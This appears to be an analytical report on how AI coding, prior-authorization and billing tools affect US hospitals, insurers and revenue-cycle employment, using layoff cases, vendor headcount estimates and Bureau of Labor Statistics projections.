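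Paying staff to appeal a $50 reduction isn't worthwhile, since contesting a denial costs an average of $57.23. It may be worthwhile to appeal if software writes and files the appeal. Automated downcoding could therefore lead hospitals to file many small appeals that they wouldn't have filed before, and insurers would probably use software to answer them. The hospital association says that insurers often reverse these reductions on appeal, which would give hospitals more reason to file.

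Such disputes could cancel out the time saved by automating the coding of inpatient stays. In a rough calculation, a hospital with 20,000 stays a year and 30 minutes of coding for each would save 4,600 hours with a tool that cuts coding time by 46 percent. If insurers responded by rejecting diagnoses they would previously have accepted, and each dispute took a nurse three hours, about 1,530 new disputes would use up the whole saving. If 60 percent of the stays were complex, as at the fast-growing hospitals in the Blue Cross data, that would be a dispute over only about 13 percent of the complex stays.

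Insurers' response to hospitals' use of AI may also hurt hospitals that don't use it. An insurer that lowers its rates for everyone, or downcodes by formula, also cuts payments to hospitals whose coding hasn't changed. Dai and colleagues expect late adopters to miss the temporary gain and then be paid the lower rates that insurers set after other hospitals' gains. This pressures the remaining hospitals to buy the tools, even if they would prefer that nobody had them.

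Hospitals can bill for more complex stays and lose more money to denials in the same year. Final denials rose in 2025, according to Kodiak's data, and the association's analysis shows that its plans paid more for complex stays that year. The $942 million is therefore not enough to show that hospitals are winning, though Emerson (2026), in *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war*, presents it as a sign that they may be.

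Political opposition may limit downcoding. Several plans have paused, delayed or withdrawn downcoding policies after doctors and state regulators objected, and legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict downcoding that uses AI.

### Prior authorization and the Peterson workshop

The claim that AI is already adding work rests largely on the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), an account published in April of a workshop the institute held in January. Those attending were senior people from health systems, insurers, technology companies, investment firms and federal agencies. Several described "bot wars," in which automated exchanges between providers and insurers increase the number of messages for each prior authorization. One provider complained that "bots don't get tired of asking questions," so the queue of requests to review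 keeps growing.

The institute, citing a 2024 journal article, reports that each submission cycle costs an insurer $40 to $50 and a provider $20 to $30. At the midpoints, one cycle costs the two sides a total of $70. If a request takes 1.2 cycles on average, it costs $84. If AI then cut the cost of a cycle by 40 percent, to $42, but the average rose to two cycles because asking for more cost each side less, the request would still cost $84, even though both organizations could truthfully report that AI had cut their cost per submission by 40 percent.

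The workshop is weak evidence that this is happening. Participants spoke on condition of anonymity, and the institute did not count messages, cycles or staff hours. The institute concludes that AI has not reduced costs across the system, but its supporting text shows only that nobody has yet demonstrated a reduction. As a partial check, KFF's counts show that requests per Medicare Advantage member stayed flat through 2024, so AI had not yet caused a surge in new requests there. But KFF counts decisions, so it would miss extra messages about the same request.

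Caroline Pearson, the institute's executive director, said hospitals and insurers agreed "in private," with complete certainty, that scribes were increasing coding intensity. Hospitals have reason to deny this, which gives their agreement some weight, but Pearson also said in Axios' *AI's unintended consequences* (2026) that good data for 2025 didn't yet exist. AHIP, the insurers' trade group, told Axios that plans use AI responsibly and are simplifying prior authorization.

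Pearson says AI could make the process more efficient, but "no one has an incentive" to use it to remove friction. The institute cites estimates that prior authorization may reduce medical and drug spending by as much as 5 percent. An insurer that dropped it to save on paperwork could pay out far more in additional claims than it saved.

### Ways to remove the work

#### Shared rules

Much of the back-and-forth happens because insurers have different requirements. Four large insurers together require authorization for more than 5,000 procedure codes, but all four require it for only 3 percent of them. If insurers agreed on one list and one set of criteria, hospitals could prepare every request the same way, and software would make fewer mistakes about which rule applies. The federal authorization rules standardize how hospitals and insurers exchange information but leave the criteria to each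 insurer.

Most of the evidence for shared rules comes from abroad. Richman and colleagues, for example, found lower billing costs in Germany and the Netherlands. Those countries differ from the United States in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much shared rules alone would save. Workshop participants thought agreement on medical criteria would require insurers to fundamentally change how they define necessary care.

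#### Decisions during the visit

Real-time systems try to settle the request while the patient is still with the doctor. If a doctor orders 18 physical therapy sessions and the guideline supports 12, the software can offer immediate approval of 12 and list the information the insurer needs to consider the other six. This could prevent a denial, a resubmission and perhaps an appeal.

UnitedHealth's pharmacy benefit company, Optum Rx, reported that a pilot at Cleveland Clinic led to 88 percent fewer appeals and 68 percent fewer denials for missing information. These are the company's own figures, and the Peterson Health Technology Institute considers existing pilots too narrow to scale up yet. Real-time systems work best on requests that already meet the criteria or lack only a document. A dispute over whether a patient needs an unusual cancer drug would still go to doctors on both sides. More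 than 50 insurers have promised to answer at least 80 percent of complete electronic requests in real time by 2027, which will provide a larger test.

#### Payment that depends less on codes

Workshop participants generally favored changing prices. Insurers could pay less for high-level visits at practices whose coding suddenly rises, or lower the rates for DRGs where complexity has grown without an increase in treatment. Over the longer term, they could set new prices for services that take less effort with AI. Changing prices doesn't require reviewing individual charts, so it could offset higher coding without creating thousands of disputes.

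This approach has not stopped overpayments in Medicare Advantage, where Medicare already reduces payments to all plans to offset their coding. A uniform cut doesn't remove the incentive to code more, because a plan that records more diagnoses than its competitors still gains, and the same would be true of hospitals. Targeted cuts would weaken that incentive, but someone would have to decide which hospitals had inflated their codes and which had started treating sicker patients, and the hospitals would contest those decisions.

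Workshop participants also suggested letting providers accept a lower rate in return for skipping advance review. This would remove the request, the decision and any appeal, and each provider could judge whether the saved work was worth the lower rate. The institute reports no results from anyone who has tried it.

An overall hospital budget, like Ontario's, does the most to reduce billing work because it removes most of the reward for coding another diagnosis. No American trial has shown how much work it would save. A fixed budget also gives hospitals less reason to treat additional patients.

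## Job cuts in billing departments and their stated causes

Since 2024, at least six US hospitals, hospital systems and doctors' groups have announced cuts to billing, coding or authorization staff while moving the work to an outside company. The five cuts with published numbers total 409 jobs. Only Revere Health in Utah said that automation was replacing its staff. The largest cut with a known number was at the billing vendor Conifer, which cut 1,037 jobs after losing a big customer.

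| Employer | Announced | Jobs | Where the work went | Reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revere Health (doctors' group) | September 2025 | 177 | IKS Health | Automated tools replace manual work |
| Trinity Health | January 2026 | 10.5% of revenue cycle positions | Unnamed vendor | Rising costs, low payments |
| Jefferson Health | January 2025 | 171 | Unnamed vendor | Efficiency |
| Bay Area Hospital | April 2024 | 27 | Unnamed vendor | Trouble hiring, vendors' staff and tools |
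| Rochester Regional Health | March 2026 | 22 | Outside company (planned) | Less duplication after technology changes |
| Montefiore | July 2026 | 12 | Datavant | Disputed between union and hospital |
| Conifer (billing vendor) | September 2026 | 1,037 | Back to the customer, at least partly | Lost contract |

### Revere Health

Revere is an independent doctors' group, not a hospital. The 177 jobs were about 7 percent of its more than 2,500 employees. It disclosed the cuts in a WARN notice, the advance notice of a mass layoff that larger US employers must file. The cuts accompanied a contract for IKS Health, a billing and technology company, to manage billing, collections and denial prevention with machine learning and automated claims processing. These tools would replace "traditional manual processes," according to a news release cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah physician group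 to lay off 177 employees*. HealthLeaders' *Transitions to AI spark mass layoffs at this Utah healthcare company* (2025) reports that Revere's leaders named the move to AI as a factor.

Christopher Mayer, an employment lawyer, went further in Medical Economics' *AI and employment law* (2026), calling the job cuts "a largely AI-driven layoff" that affected many coders. That may overstate AI's role, because IKS operates from Mumbai and Dallas and employs thousands of people, and its own staff probably took over some of the work. None of these accounts gives the number of IKS employees who now handle Revere's claims. If 60 do, for example, software can have replaced at most about 117 of the 177 jobs. Doctors' groups bill mostly for visits that need only a few codes, so a system that works for Revere might fail on long inpatient records.

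### Hospitals that outsourced their billing

Trinity Health, a Catholic system with 92 hospitals, declined to say how many people lost their jobs, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trinity Health cuts revenue cycle workforce by 10.5%*. If 3 to 5 percent of its about 133,000 employees work in the revenue cycle, a 10.5 percent cut would be 420 to 700 jobs, more than in all the hospital cases with known job counts combined.

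Healthcare Dive reports that Trinity blamed low payments from insurers, higher prices for drugs and supplies, staff shortages and federal cuts. Trinity had roughly broken even in its latest fiscal year, with an operating loss of $12.2 million on revenue of $25.4 billion, but it expected changes in federal policy to reduce its revenue by as much as $1.5 billion a year. This explains why Trinity wanted to spend less, but not how a vendor could do the same work for less money. The vendor might pay lower wages, use more software, or both, so Trinity's statement is compatible with AI playing a large role or none.

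Trinity's outsourcing also extended beyond billing. In September 2026, Trinity announced that it would lay off 557 information technology (IT) workers and outsource some of their work, again citing financial pressure, according to Healthcare Dive's *Trinity Health to lay off 557 IT workers* (2026).

Jefferson Health in Philadelphia laid off people in billing, prior authorization and clinical documentation, and wouldn't name the company that took over their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Jefferson Health is laying off 171 back-office employees in March*. Jefferson was also moving the hospitals of Einstein Healthcare Network, acquired in 2021, to new clinical and billing software, and some of the people it laid off worked at Einstein. Merging two billing systems can eliminate jobs without any AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Jefferson is laying off about 1%, or roughly 600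 to 700* (2025) describes a second round of layoffs across Jefferson, in October 2025, as an effort to become more efficient after a decade of acquisitions.

Bay Area Hospital in Coos Bay, Oregon, gave the most specific explanation for its cuts. Its chief financial officer, Mary Lou Tate, said the hospital was outsourcing its whole billing department mainly to reach trained workers, who were increasingly moving to specialized vendors. The hospital had trouble finding qualified people locally, competed with employers who hired remote staff nationwide, and couldn't afford new software. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Oregon hospital plans layoffs amid RCM outsourcing*, Tate mentioned AI only as one of the tools many vendors have.

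Iowa-based UnityPoint Health announced 207 job cuts in April 2026. These were in IT and should not be counted as billing cuts, although the health system sometimes appears in lists of billing layoffs. KHAK's *UnityPoint Health Cuts Over 200 Iowa IT Jobs, Outsource Operations* reports that revenue cycle cuts would follow once the system had settled its plans with outside companies.

Many more hospitals have outsourced billing without publishing job numbers. Becker's Hospital Review's *13 health systems outsourcing RCM functions* (2025) gives a job number for only one of the 13, Jefferson. Outsourcing doesn't necessarily eliminate jobs, because staff can move from the hospital's payroll to the vendor's. At Northeast Alabama Regional Medical Center, for example, the revenue cycle team was to transfer to Conifer.

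Some larger cuts may also include billing staff. Emory Healthcare in Atlanta eliminated an undisclosed number of finance and revenue cycle jobs in August 2025 (Becker's ASC Review, *Hospital, health system layoffs in 2025*, 2025). Wellstar, a hospital system in Georgia, cut about 2 percent of its workforce in July 2026, mainly in corporate and administrative roles (Kuchno, *Wellstar cuts 761 jobs*, 2026).

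### Disputed cases in New York

The 12 people laid off at Montefiore, a hospital in the Bronx, were utilization review nurses, who justify patients' stays to their health plans. According to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026), their union said AI software from Datavant, a health data company, had replaced them. Montefiore described the product as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork, and a spokesman called the union's claims "inaccurate and misleading." Marilyn Shuler, one of the nurses, said the job often involved complex discussions about medication changes and discharge planning, which would be difficult for AI.

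The nurses' contract gives both sides a reason to dispute whether AI caused the job cuts. After a 41-day strike in early 2026, the nurses won a clause that requires Montefiore to meet with them if artificial intelligence "causes a diminishment" in staffing. The union filed a grievance, saying no such meeting took place. Montefiore's executives replied that they don't know exactly which technology Datavant uses, so the clause may not apply, according to Hughes (2026), in *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses to Replace Them With Outsourced AI*. Outsiders can't tell how much of the work software has taken over without a count of the people at Datavant who now do it.

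In northern New York, Rochester Regional Health planned to eliminate coding jobs at two hospitals. It said the change followed earlier technology and workflow updates meant to reduce duplication. Union members and supporters objected to a plan to outsource the work, and more than 1,000 people signed a petition against the layoffs, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems cutting IT jobs, coding roles* (2026). Both explanations could be correct, since software may have reduced the coding work before the health system decided to outsource the rest.

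### Billing vendors and insurers

Conifer, which belongs to the hospital chain Tenet Healthcare, processes about $25 billion in patient revenue a year for more than 600 clients. On September 8, 2026, it filed notice that it would lay off 1,037 workers in Dallas from November 2 (US WARN layoff notices, *Conifer's Health Solutions*). *Conifer to lay off over 1,000 workers* (Wicklund, 2026) links the cuts to the departure of CommonSpirit Health, a large Catholic hospital system that had been a client since 2012.

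CommonSpirit decided to bring the work back in-house rather than hire another vendor, in a transition that CommonSpirit (2026) expected to take up to 11 months. Its chief financial officer believed it could collect significantly more money that way, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CommonSpirit's net loss widens to $3.4B amid Conifer exit* (2026), and it expected to pay $2.2 billion to leave the contract. Many of the 1,037 jobs may therefore reappear at CommonSpirit, perhaps filled by some of the same people. But CommonSpirit's announcement didn't include a hiring target, so the net loss could be anywhere from almost zero to more than a thousand jobs.

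Becker's Hospital Review's *Conifer investment push will go beyond AI, Tenet CEO says* reports that when the deal was announced, Tenet's chief executive, Saum Sutaria, told investors that Conifer would use AI to augment what people do "or in some cases, replace what people are doing." This plan for future cuts doesn't show that AI caused the ones in Dallas. Conifer had cut jobs after losing work before ChatGPT existed. Becker's Hospital Review's *Conifer to close Kentucky office, lay off 136* reports that it did so in Louisville after a client's hospitals changed owners.

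The most comparable layoffs at insurers also followed a lost contract or a market exit. Aetna announced 313 layoffs in February 2026 after losing a contract, according to Xtalks' *Healthcare layoffs 2026* (2026). Baylor Scott & White Health Plan in Texas planned to cut 321 jobs as it left the state's Medicaid managed care market, according to Becker's ASC Review's *7 hospital, health system layoffs in April*.

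### Telling AI, outsourcing and offshoring apart

A hospital can cut a clerk's job by automating the work, outsourcing it to another employer in the United States, or offshoring it to India, the Philippines or another country. Automation reduces the total number of people doing the work, while outsourcing and offshoring move the job elsewhere. When the job stays in the United States, the same person sometimes keeps it under the new employer. One vendor contract can combine all three, and the hospital's layoff notice looks the same whichever is the main cause.

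Suppose a hospital employs 100 billing clerks at $60,000 each, or $6 million a year, and then hands the work to a vendor. The vendor's software eliminates 40 percent of the work, and 60 people abroad do the rest at $15,000 each, or $900,000 a year. Labor costs fall by $5.1 million a year, not counting the price of the software. AI accounts for $2.4 million of that saving if the automation is counted first, but only $600,000 if the move abroad is counted first.

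| Change counted first | Saving credited to software | Saving credited to cheaper labor |
|---|---|---|
| Software | $2.4 million | $2.7 million |
| Cheaper labor | $0.6 million | $4.5 million |

Software that replaces 40 clerks saves $2.4 million if the clerks are in the United States, but only $600,000 if they are abroad. The vendor could therefore truthfully attribute nearly half of the total saving to AI, and a critic only an eighth. Either way, the United States loses 100 jobs, of which 60 end up abroad and 40 disappear.

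The example also shows how offshoring can slow automation. A tool that replaces one clerk is worth up to $60,000 a year if the clerk works in Ohio, but only up to $15,000 if the clerk works in Manila. If the tool later becomes cheap enough, the next jobs cut will be those abroad, which American layoff notices don't cover.

HFMA's *How to optimize the revenue cycle workforce in 2026* (2026) recommends using AI for high-volume work that follows rules and a "global workforce" for scale and complexity. It lists complex denials, appeals and code checking among the tasks for domestic or foreign specialists. Hospital executives say their current staff will move into similar jobs once software takes over the routine work. If hospitals follow HFMA's advice, AI could make such jobs more common, but the jobs might not stay in the United States.

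### Headcount at the vendors

If vendors hired one worker for each hospital worker displaced, their headcounts would grow about as fast as their business. The best available test is IKS Health, listed in India as Inventurus Knowledge Solutions. IKS Health (2026) reported that revenue grew 20 percent and profit 48 percent in the year to March 2026.

Another of the company's published measures is adjusted operating profit per employee, before interest, tax and depreciation. It rose from 0.63 million to 0.88 million rupees in the same year, according to the investment newsletter exencialrp, in *Inventurus Knowledge Solutions Ltd*. The newsletter also gives the profit margins, so the number of employees can be estimated:

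employees = revenue × profit margin / profit per employee.

For the year to March 2025, this gives 26.6 billion rupees × 30.7 percent / 0.63 million rupees, or about 13,000 people. For the following year, it gives 31.9 billion × 35.6 percent / 0.88 million, or about 12,900. IKS therefore seems to have increased its revenue by a fifth without adding staff. The newsletter also reports that management described a fall in the number of clinically trained employees as intentional and attributed it to a change in how the company delivers its services.

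Software doing more of the work would produce this result, but so could a weaker rupee. IKS earns most of its revenue in the United States, so its revenue in rupees rises when the rupee falls, even if the company does no extra work. IKS may also have raised prices or dropped less profitable clients. The estimate itself depends on how IKS averages its headcount over the year and on a newsletter written by software. Published headcounts also differ. Google Finance's *Inventurus Knowledge Solutions Ltd* lists 9,700 employees, while *Inventurus Knowledge Solutions Ltd* on the investor data site Screener gives about 16,000, which may include staff who joined when IKS bought TruBridge, a billing company for small hospitals.

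Providers can also outsource work to IKS Health without announcing layoffs. In June 2026, the company said it had taken over all the coding for Axia Women's Health, a US medical group. In its release, it emphasized $12 million a year in extra cash, not lower labor costs.

Sagility, an Indian-listed company that works mainly for insurers, has about 51,000 employees, according to Screener. Its latest quarterly revenue was 23 percent higher than a year earlier. Revenue per employee is about 1.6 million rupees a year, less than $20,000 at recent exchange rates. A full-time US billing clerk earns considerably more than that, so a vendor with a workforce like Sagility's could undercut a hospital's own billing department without using AI.

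The other large vendors, R1, Ensemble, Omega Healthcare and AGS Health, are harder to assess because they are privately held and don't have to publish the numbers needed for the same calculation. Tenet has a global business center in the Philippines, according to Healthcare Dive, and Sutaria said the investment in Conifer would cover both its domestic and global centers. Tenet hasn't said how it will divide Conifer's work between them.

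### Jobs that disappear without a layoff

Layoff counts leave out vacant jobs that an employer eliminates. UPMC, a Pennsylvania hospital system that also runs a health plan, laid off 200 people in June 2026 and eliminated 300 vacancies (Halleman, 2026, *UPMC to lay off 200 employees, cut 300 open positions*). In September, Dartmouth Health in New Hampshire laid off 124 people and eliminated 303 vacancies, citing rising costs and operating losses (Twenter, 2026, *Dartmouth Health lays off 124, cuts 303 open positions*). Layoffs made up about a third of the 927 positions the two systems cut. Neither system's figures are specific to billing, and some of the vacancies might have stayed empty anyway.

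Layoff announcements also don't include the gradual reduction that Wachter expects. Suppose 200 people work in billing, 15 percent leave each year, and the hospital replaces half of them. After three years, the department would have about 158 people. It would have lost about 42 jobs without layoffs, which is more than Bay Area, Rochester or Montefiore cut. This would affect people looking for their first coding job more than those who already have one.

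Even layoffs often go unreported. Hoodline's *Houston hospital cafeteria jobs on the chopping block* (2026) explains that the federal WARN law generally requires employers with 100 or more employees to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. The law generally doesn't cover layoffs of fewer than 50 people at one site, although some states have stricter rules. The cuts at Bay Area, Rochester and Montefiore were all below that threshold, and became public through the hospitals, unions and the press. Mayer notes that the law doesn't cover most small medical practices, and expects AI layoffs in health care to be small.

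A layoff notice can also cover only part of a larger cut. Virginia Mason Franciscan Health in Washington state filed a notice for 116 workers, and a spokesperson said it covered the one group of employees that met the reporting rules, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *116 workers to be laid off in Virginia Mason ‘transition’*. The health system was also changing other virtual services and administrative functions. Counts can be wrong for other reasons. UnityPoint's 207 IT jobs appeared as about 189 in Iowa's records, perhaps because some were in other states. Employers can also revise their plans after filing.

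### Do hospitals redeploy their staff?

Executives often say that people whose tasks are automated move to other work. Lee Schwamm, chief digital health officer at Yale New Haven Health, gave the most precise account in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems redeploy staff in the AI era*. Schwamm said that nearly all of the health system's AI and automation had changed what staff do each day or "allowed us to eliminate vacancies," rather than leading to layoffs. For example, financial counselors who used to look up patients' Medicaid coverage now spend more time in the emergency department, enrolling patients in person.

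An eliminated vacancy is still a lost job if the hospital would otherwise have filled it. Schwamm didn't say how many vacancies Yale New Haven had eliminated or how many counselors it now employs, so the statement doesn't show whether the workforce is stable or slowly shrinking.

Children's Nebraska, a hospital in Omaha, says an AI agent that checks Medicaid eligibility frees 5,824 hours a year for a four-person patient access team, whose members had spent about 70 percent of their shifts on routine tasks. The 5,824 hours are exactly 70 percent of the 8,320 hours that four people work in a standard full-time year of 2,080 hours each. The hospital therefore appears to have assumed that the software eliminates all the routine work and that staff spend no time checking results or handling exceptions. Half that saving would still equal the work of 1.4 full-time employees. The hospital says the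 time goes to helping families in person, which is plausible for a team this small, but it hasn't reported whether the team still has four members.

TechTarget reports that UC Davis Health struggles to fill coding jobs even though it offers California-level salaries and fully remote work. Tami McMasters Gomez, who oversees coding there, says AI augments the coders and doesn't replace them. The same report cites a national coder shortage of up to 30 percent. If a department has 100 budgeted positions and only 70 coders, software could take over 30 percent of the work before any coder became redundant. The hospital could then easily cut the budget for the 30 empty positions.

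The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026), which audits federal programs for Congress, says AI could make coders faster "or replace them entirely." It also reports a vendor's claim that a five-hospital system cut its emergency department coding costs by more than $1 million a year. At an assumed $75,000 per coder, including benefits, that would cover about 13 jobs. If the saving is real, the system employed fewer coders, paid fewer contractors or avoided hiring, but the claim doesn't show which.

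Health care executives interviewed for the consulting firm BRG's *AI's Real Disruption* (2026) consistently rejected the idea of mass displacement, but the report contains no headcounts. Testing such statements would require a hospital to publish how many revenue cycle positions it budgeted and filled before and after automation, and what had happened to the people who held them a year later.

### Why an employer might misstate AI's part

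An employer may exaggerate AI's role in job cuts because automation sounds better than losing money or moving jobs to India. Vendors also benefit when customers credit their technology, and Revere's remark about manual processes came in a news release about its partnership with a vendor. Companies with shareholders have another reason to exaggerate, because investors may reward a promise of lower labor costs. Sutaria's comment about replacing what people do came on a call with investors. Most of the hospitals that cut billing staff are nonprofits, which have no shareholders but still have to impress lenders and boards.

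Hospitals also have reasons not to attribute job cuts to AI. If Montefiore had admitted that AI replaced nurses, it might have had to negotiate with their union. Hospitals also need their remaining staff to help test and correct the software, and people are less likely to help if they expect it to take their jobs. Citing "financial pressure" avoids this problem and is usually true. Outsourcing makes it even easier to leave AI out, because a hospital that buys a finished service can truthfully say that it laid people off to save money and does not know how much of the work software now does.

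## What national employment data and forecasts show

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment of medical records specialists, the occupation that includes medical coders, will grow 8 percent between 2025 and 2035. This is weak evidence that AI won't eliminate coding jobs, because the bureau assumes technology will advance at about its past pace. The latest federal counts don't show a fall in coding jobs, but several thousand could disappear before the counts clearly showed a decline.

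### Jobs, pay and projections

No official occupation matches revenue cycle work exactly, so the table lists the six that come closest. Pay is the national median in the first year of each projection.

| Occupation | Jobs | Median pay | Projected change | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records specialists | 200,700 | $51,140 | +8% | 2025–35 |
| Billing and posting clerks | 429,800 | $47,170 | 0% | 2024–34 |
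| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 850,000 | $44,640 | +4% | 2024–34 |
| Insurance claims and policy processing clerks | 256,700 | $48,450 | −4% | 2024–34 |
| Claims adjusters, examiners and investigators | 376,100 | $78,000 | −5% | 2025–35 |
| Medical transcriptionists | 42,000 | $40,410 | −4% | 2025–35 |

Many of the people counted in the table do not work on hospital bills. Billing clerks work in every kind of business. About 18 percent of financial clerks, the wider group that includes them, work in health care and social assistance, or about 215,000 people, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Financial Clerks*. Claims adjusters mostly deal with damaged cars and buildings. Only 7 percent of them, about 26,000, work for health insurers, at a median wage of $59,800, according to the Bureau's *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators*. Medical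 secretaries process insurance payments and arrange admissions, but they also prepare reports and take simple medical histories, according to the Bureau's *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants*. The table omits nurses who write appeals because federal statistics group them with all other registered nurses.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that hospitals employ 28 percent of medical records specialists, or about 56,000 people, at median pay of $59,120. Another 7 percent work in "management of companies," a category that can include the head offices of hospital systems. Data USA, a website that republishes Census Bureau surveys, gives a hospital share of 58.9 percent, or about 114,000 people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers, while the Census Bureau asks households where people work. A coder who works from home for a hospital system's central office might count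 as a hospital employee in one survey but not in the other. That may not explain the whole gap, and the number of these specialists in hospitals remains uncertain by a factor of about two.

### Changes since 2022

Coding jobs seem to have grown recently. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) projected 13,800 more medical records specialists, an increase of 7.1 percent. That implies about 195,000 jobs in 2024, and from that base the count rose by roughly 3 percent in the following year.

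The number of billing clerks fell by 5.8 percent between 2022 and 2024, a loss of 26,500 jobs. The 2022 figure, 456,300, comes from CareerFitter's *Financial Clerk*, which reproduces an earlier edition of the government's guide. The number of insurance claims clerks fell by less than 1 percent over the same two years.

O*NET OnLine, a Labor Department database, lists 696,600 medical secretaries for 2022. By 2024 there were 850,000, an increase of 22 percent. The government expects the whole health care and social assistance sector to grow less than 10 percent in a decade, so some of this increase probably came from employers or statisticians classifying jobs differently. If about a sixth of the added secretaries had previously been counted as billing clerks, that would explain the entire fall in billing clerks. The count of billing clerks also includes other industries, so the decline could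 have come from outside health care.

### How the government projects jobs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects the labor force and the whole economy first, then employment in each industry, and finally each occupation's share of that industry's jobs. In simplified form,

jobs in an occupation = sum over industries of (industry employment × occupation's share).

Suppose hospitals in one state employ 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are coders. If hospital employment grows 9.5 percent and the coders' share of those jobs stays the same, the state will have 1,095 coders. With the same growth, the number stays at about 1,000 if software cuts the coders' share by 9 percent, and falls to 767 if software cuts it by 30 percent.

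The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) projects 9.5 percent growth for private health care and social assistance as a whole. The 8 percent projected for medical records specialists, the occupation that includes coders, is not far below that. The coder projection is therefore mostly a forecast that an aging population will need more care, and that each unit of care will need nearly as many coders as before.

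The agency acknowledges this weakness. It assumes that productivity will rise as it has in the past, and warns that if technology advances much faster, its methods "are unlikely to yield reasonable results." It says it has no data on how AI will affect productivity in different industries, and considers any adjustment for this highly speculative. It also assumes full employment in the final year, so the projections can't show mass unemployment from AI, whatever happens to particular occupations.

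Analysts at the Bureau of Labor Statistics change an occupation's projected share when they find convincing evidence, according to the Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. But the adjustments can be small. In a table of reasons for its 2024–34 projections, the Bureau wrote that software and AI "will automate much of this work" for claims adjusters, yet it projected their employment to fall by only about 5 percent. For medical records specialists, the Bureau wrote in its career guide only that AI coding tools "may affect the demand." Projected growth for these specialists rose slightly between the last two editions, from 7.1 to 7.8 percent.

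#### Two earlier judgments

Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, defend this caution with two examples. In the mid-2000s, BLS saw digital cameras replacing film and projected that employment of photographic process workers would fall 23.6 percent from 2004 to 2014. In the 2010s, it declined to adjust its projections for truck drivers, despite widespread talk of self-driving trucks. The number of heavy truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023.

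The film example also shows that analysts can correctly identify a technology and still underestimate the job losses. Employment of photographic process workers fell from 86,300 to 28,800 over the decade. That 67 percent decline was nearly three times the projected rate. By 2023, 9,200 were left.

Medical coding resembles film processing in that employers are already using the new technology, and no safety regulator has to approve it first. But digital cameras removed the need to develop film, whereas insurers still require a code for every diagnosis. Any fall in coding jobs would therefore have to come from software doing the work. Machovec, Rieley and Rolen also note that technologies usually displace workers more slowly than technologists expect, since employers need time to work out how to use them.

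#### What exposure ratings measure

Forecasts of job losses often start from exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. In August 2026, the government published its own exposure ratings for 831 occupations, described in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. The ratings combine three existing measures of what AI could do in each job with two based on records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. Analysts converted each measure to a percentile rank, took the median rank for each of the two types, and sorted the occupations into four groups from "low" to "very high."

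Even a "very high" rating is not a forecast of job losses. The categories rank occupations relative to one another, and they don't separate software that helps a worker from software that replaces one. If a model could halve the time a coder spends on tasks that make up 70 percent of the workday, the coder's exposure would be 70 percent, but the time saved would be 35 percent. Employment could fall by less than that, or not at all, if the hospital uses the saved time to code more thoroughly.

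The estimates of what AI could do also reflect the technology of mid-2023 or earlier, before agents could search a code index or work through an insurer's portal. The ratings treat tasks as independent, although one step that software can't do may keep a person involved in the whole process.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses exposure scores to decide which occupations to study. From this research, it expects generative AI to reduce employment in several office occupations, according to its *BLS approach to generative AI's impact on employment projections*. The agency's 2025–35 projections show office and administrative support losing 752,100 jobs, or 4.0 percent, the most of any major group. That group includes billing clerks and medical secretaries. Much of medical records specialists' work is just as clerical, but they belong to a health care group that the agency expects to grow 8.0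 percent.

### Medical transcription as a precedent

Medical transcriptionists turn doctors' recorded dictation into written reports. Their work is the closest precedent for medical coding because software took over writing the first draft long ago. *Medical transcriptionists* (2001), an article in the government career magazine Occupational Outlook Quarterly, reported that speech recognition let some transcriptionists type less and edit more. Transcriptionists were more likely to encounter it in radiology and pathology, where the vocabulary is more predictable. Automated coding also started in radiology.

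Almost 25 years later, transcriptionists still hold about 42,000 jobs. Speech recognition now usually writes the draft, and the transcriptionist corrects it against the recording, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Medical Transcriptionists*. The technology lets each transcriptionist handle more reports, and it also lets doctors document visits as they happen, without a transcriptionist. Hospitals now account for only 11 percent of the jobs, or about 4,600.

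The decline may be faster than official projections suggest. The 2024–34 edition projected a loss of 2,200 jobs, or 4.9 percent, which implies a starting figure of about 45,000. That would mean about 3,000 jobs disappeared between 2024 and 2025, more than the agency had projected for the whole decade. This estimate is rough because of rounding and sampling error. The next edition again projected a loss of only 1,900 jobs over ten years.

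This history partly supports hospital executives' expectation that coders will become reviewers, since transcriptionists have been employed to check machine drafts for more than twenty years. Their pay is low, at a median of $40,410, about a fifth less than medical records specialists earn. Transcriptionists in administrative and support services, which include transcription companies and temporary help firms, earn $33,280, compared with $46,750 at hospitals. A coder whose job moves from a hospital to a vendor could face a similar difference, although the current gap in coding is smaller, at $49,490 compared with $59,120 at hospitals.

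The job counts can't separate the effect of speech recognition from that of moving transcription abroad, and they don't show what happened to the people who left. The transcription precedent may also make reviewers' jobs look safer than they are. Early speech recognition couldn't detect its own mistakes, so someone had to check every report. A language model can check a list of codes against the record and the rules, though so far models have often approved their own errors.

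### AI-exposed jobs across the economy

Some occupations that the government considers exposed to AI are shrinking. The Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*, a Bloomberg story from May 2026, covers 18 such occupations with about 10 million jobs. Employment in these occupations fell 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose 0.8 percent. Excluding medical secretaries, it fell 1.6 percent, the second annual decline in a row.

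These percentages imply that medical secretaries gained roughly 125,000 jobs in a year, or about 15 percent. Growth that fast again suggests that some of the increase came from reclassification, but these figures show no sign that AI was reducing the number of people doing front-desk and insurance work in health care through May 2025.

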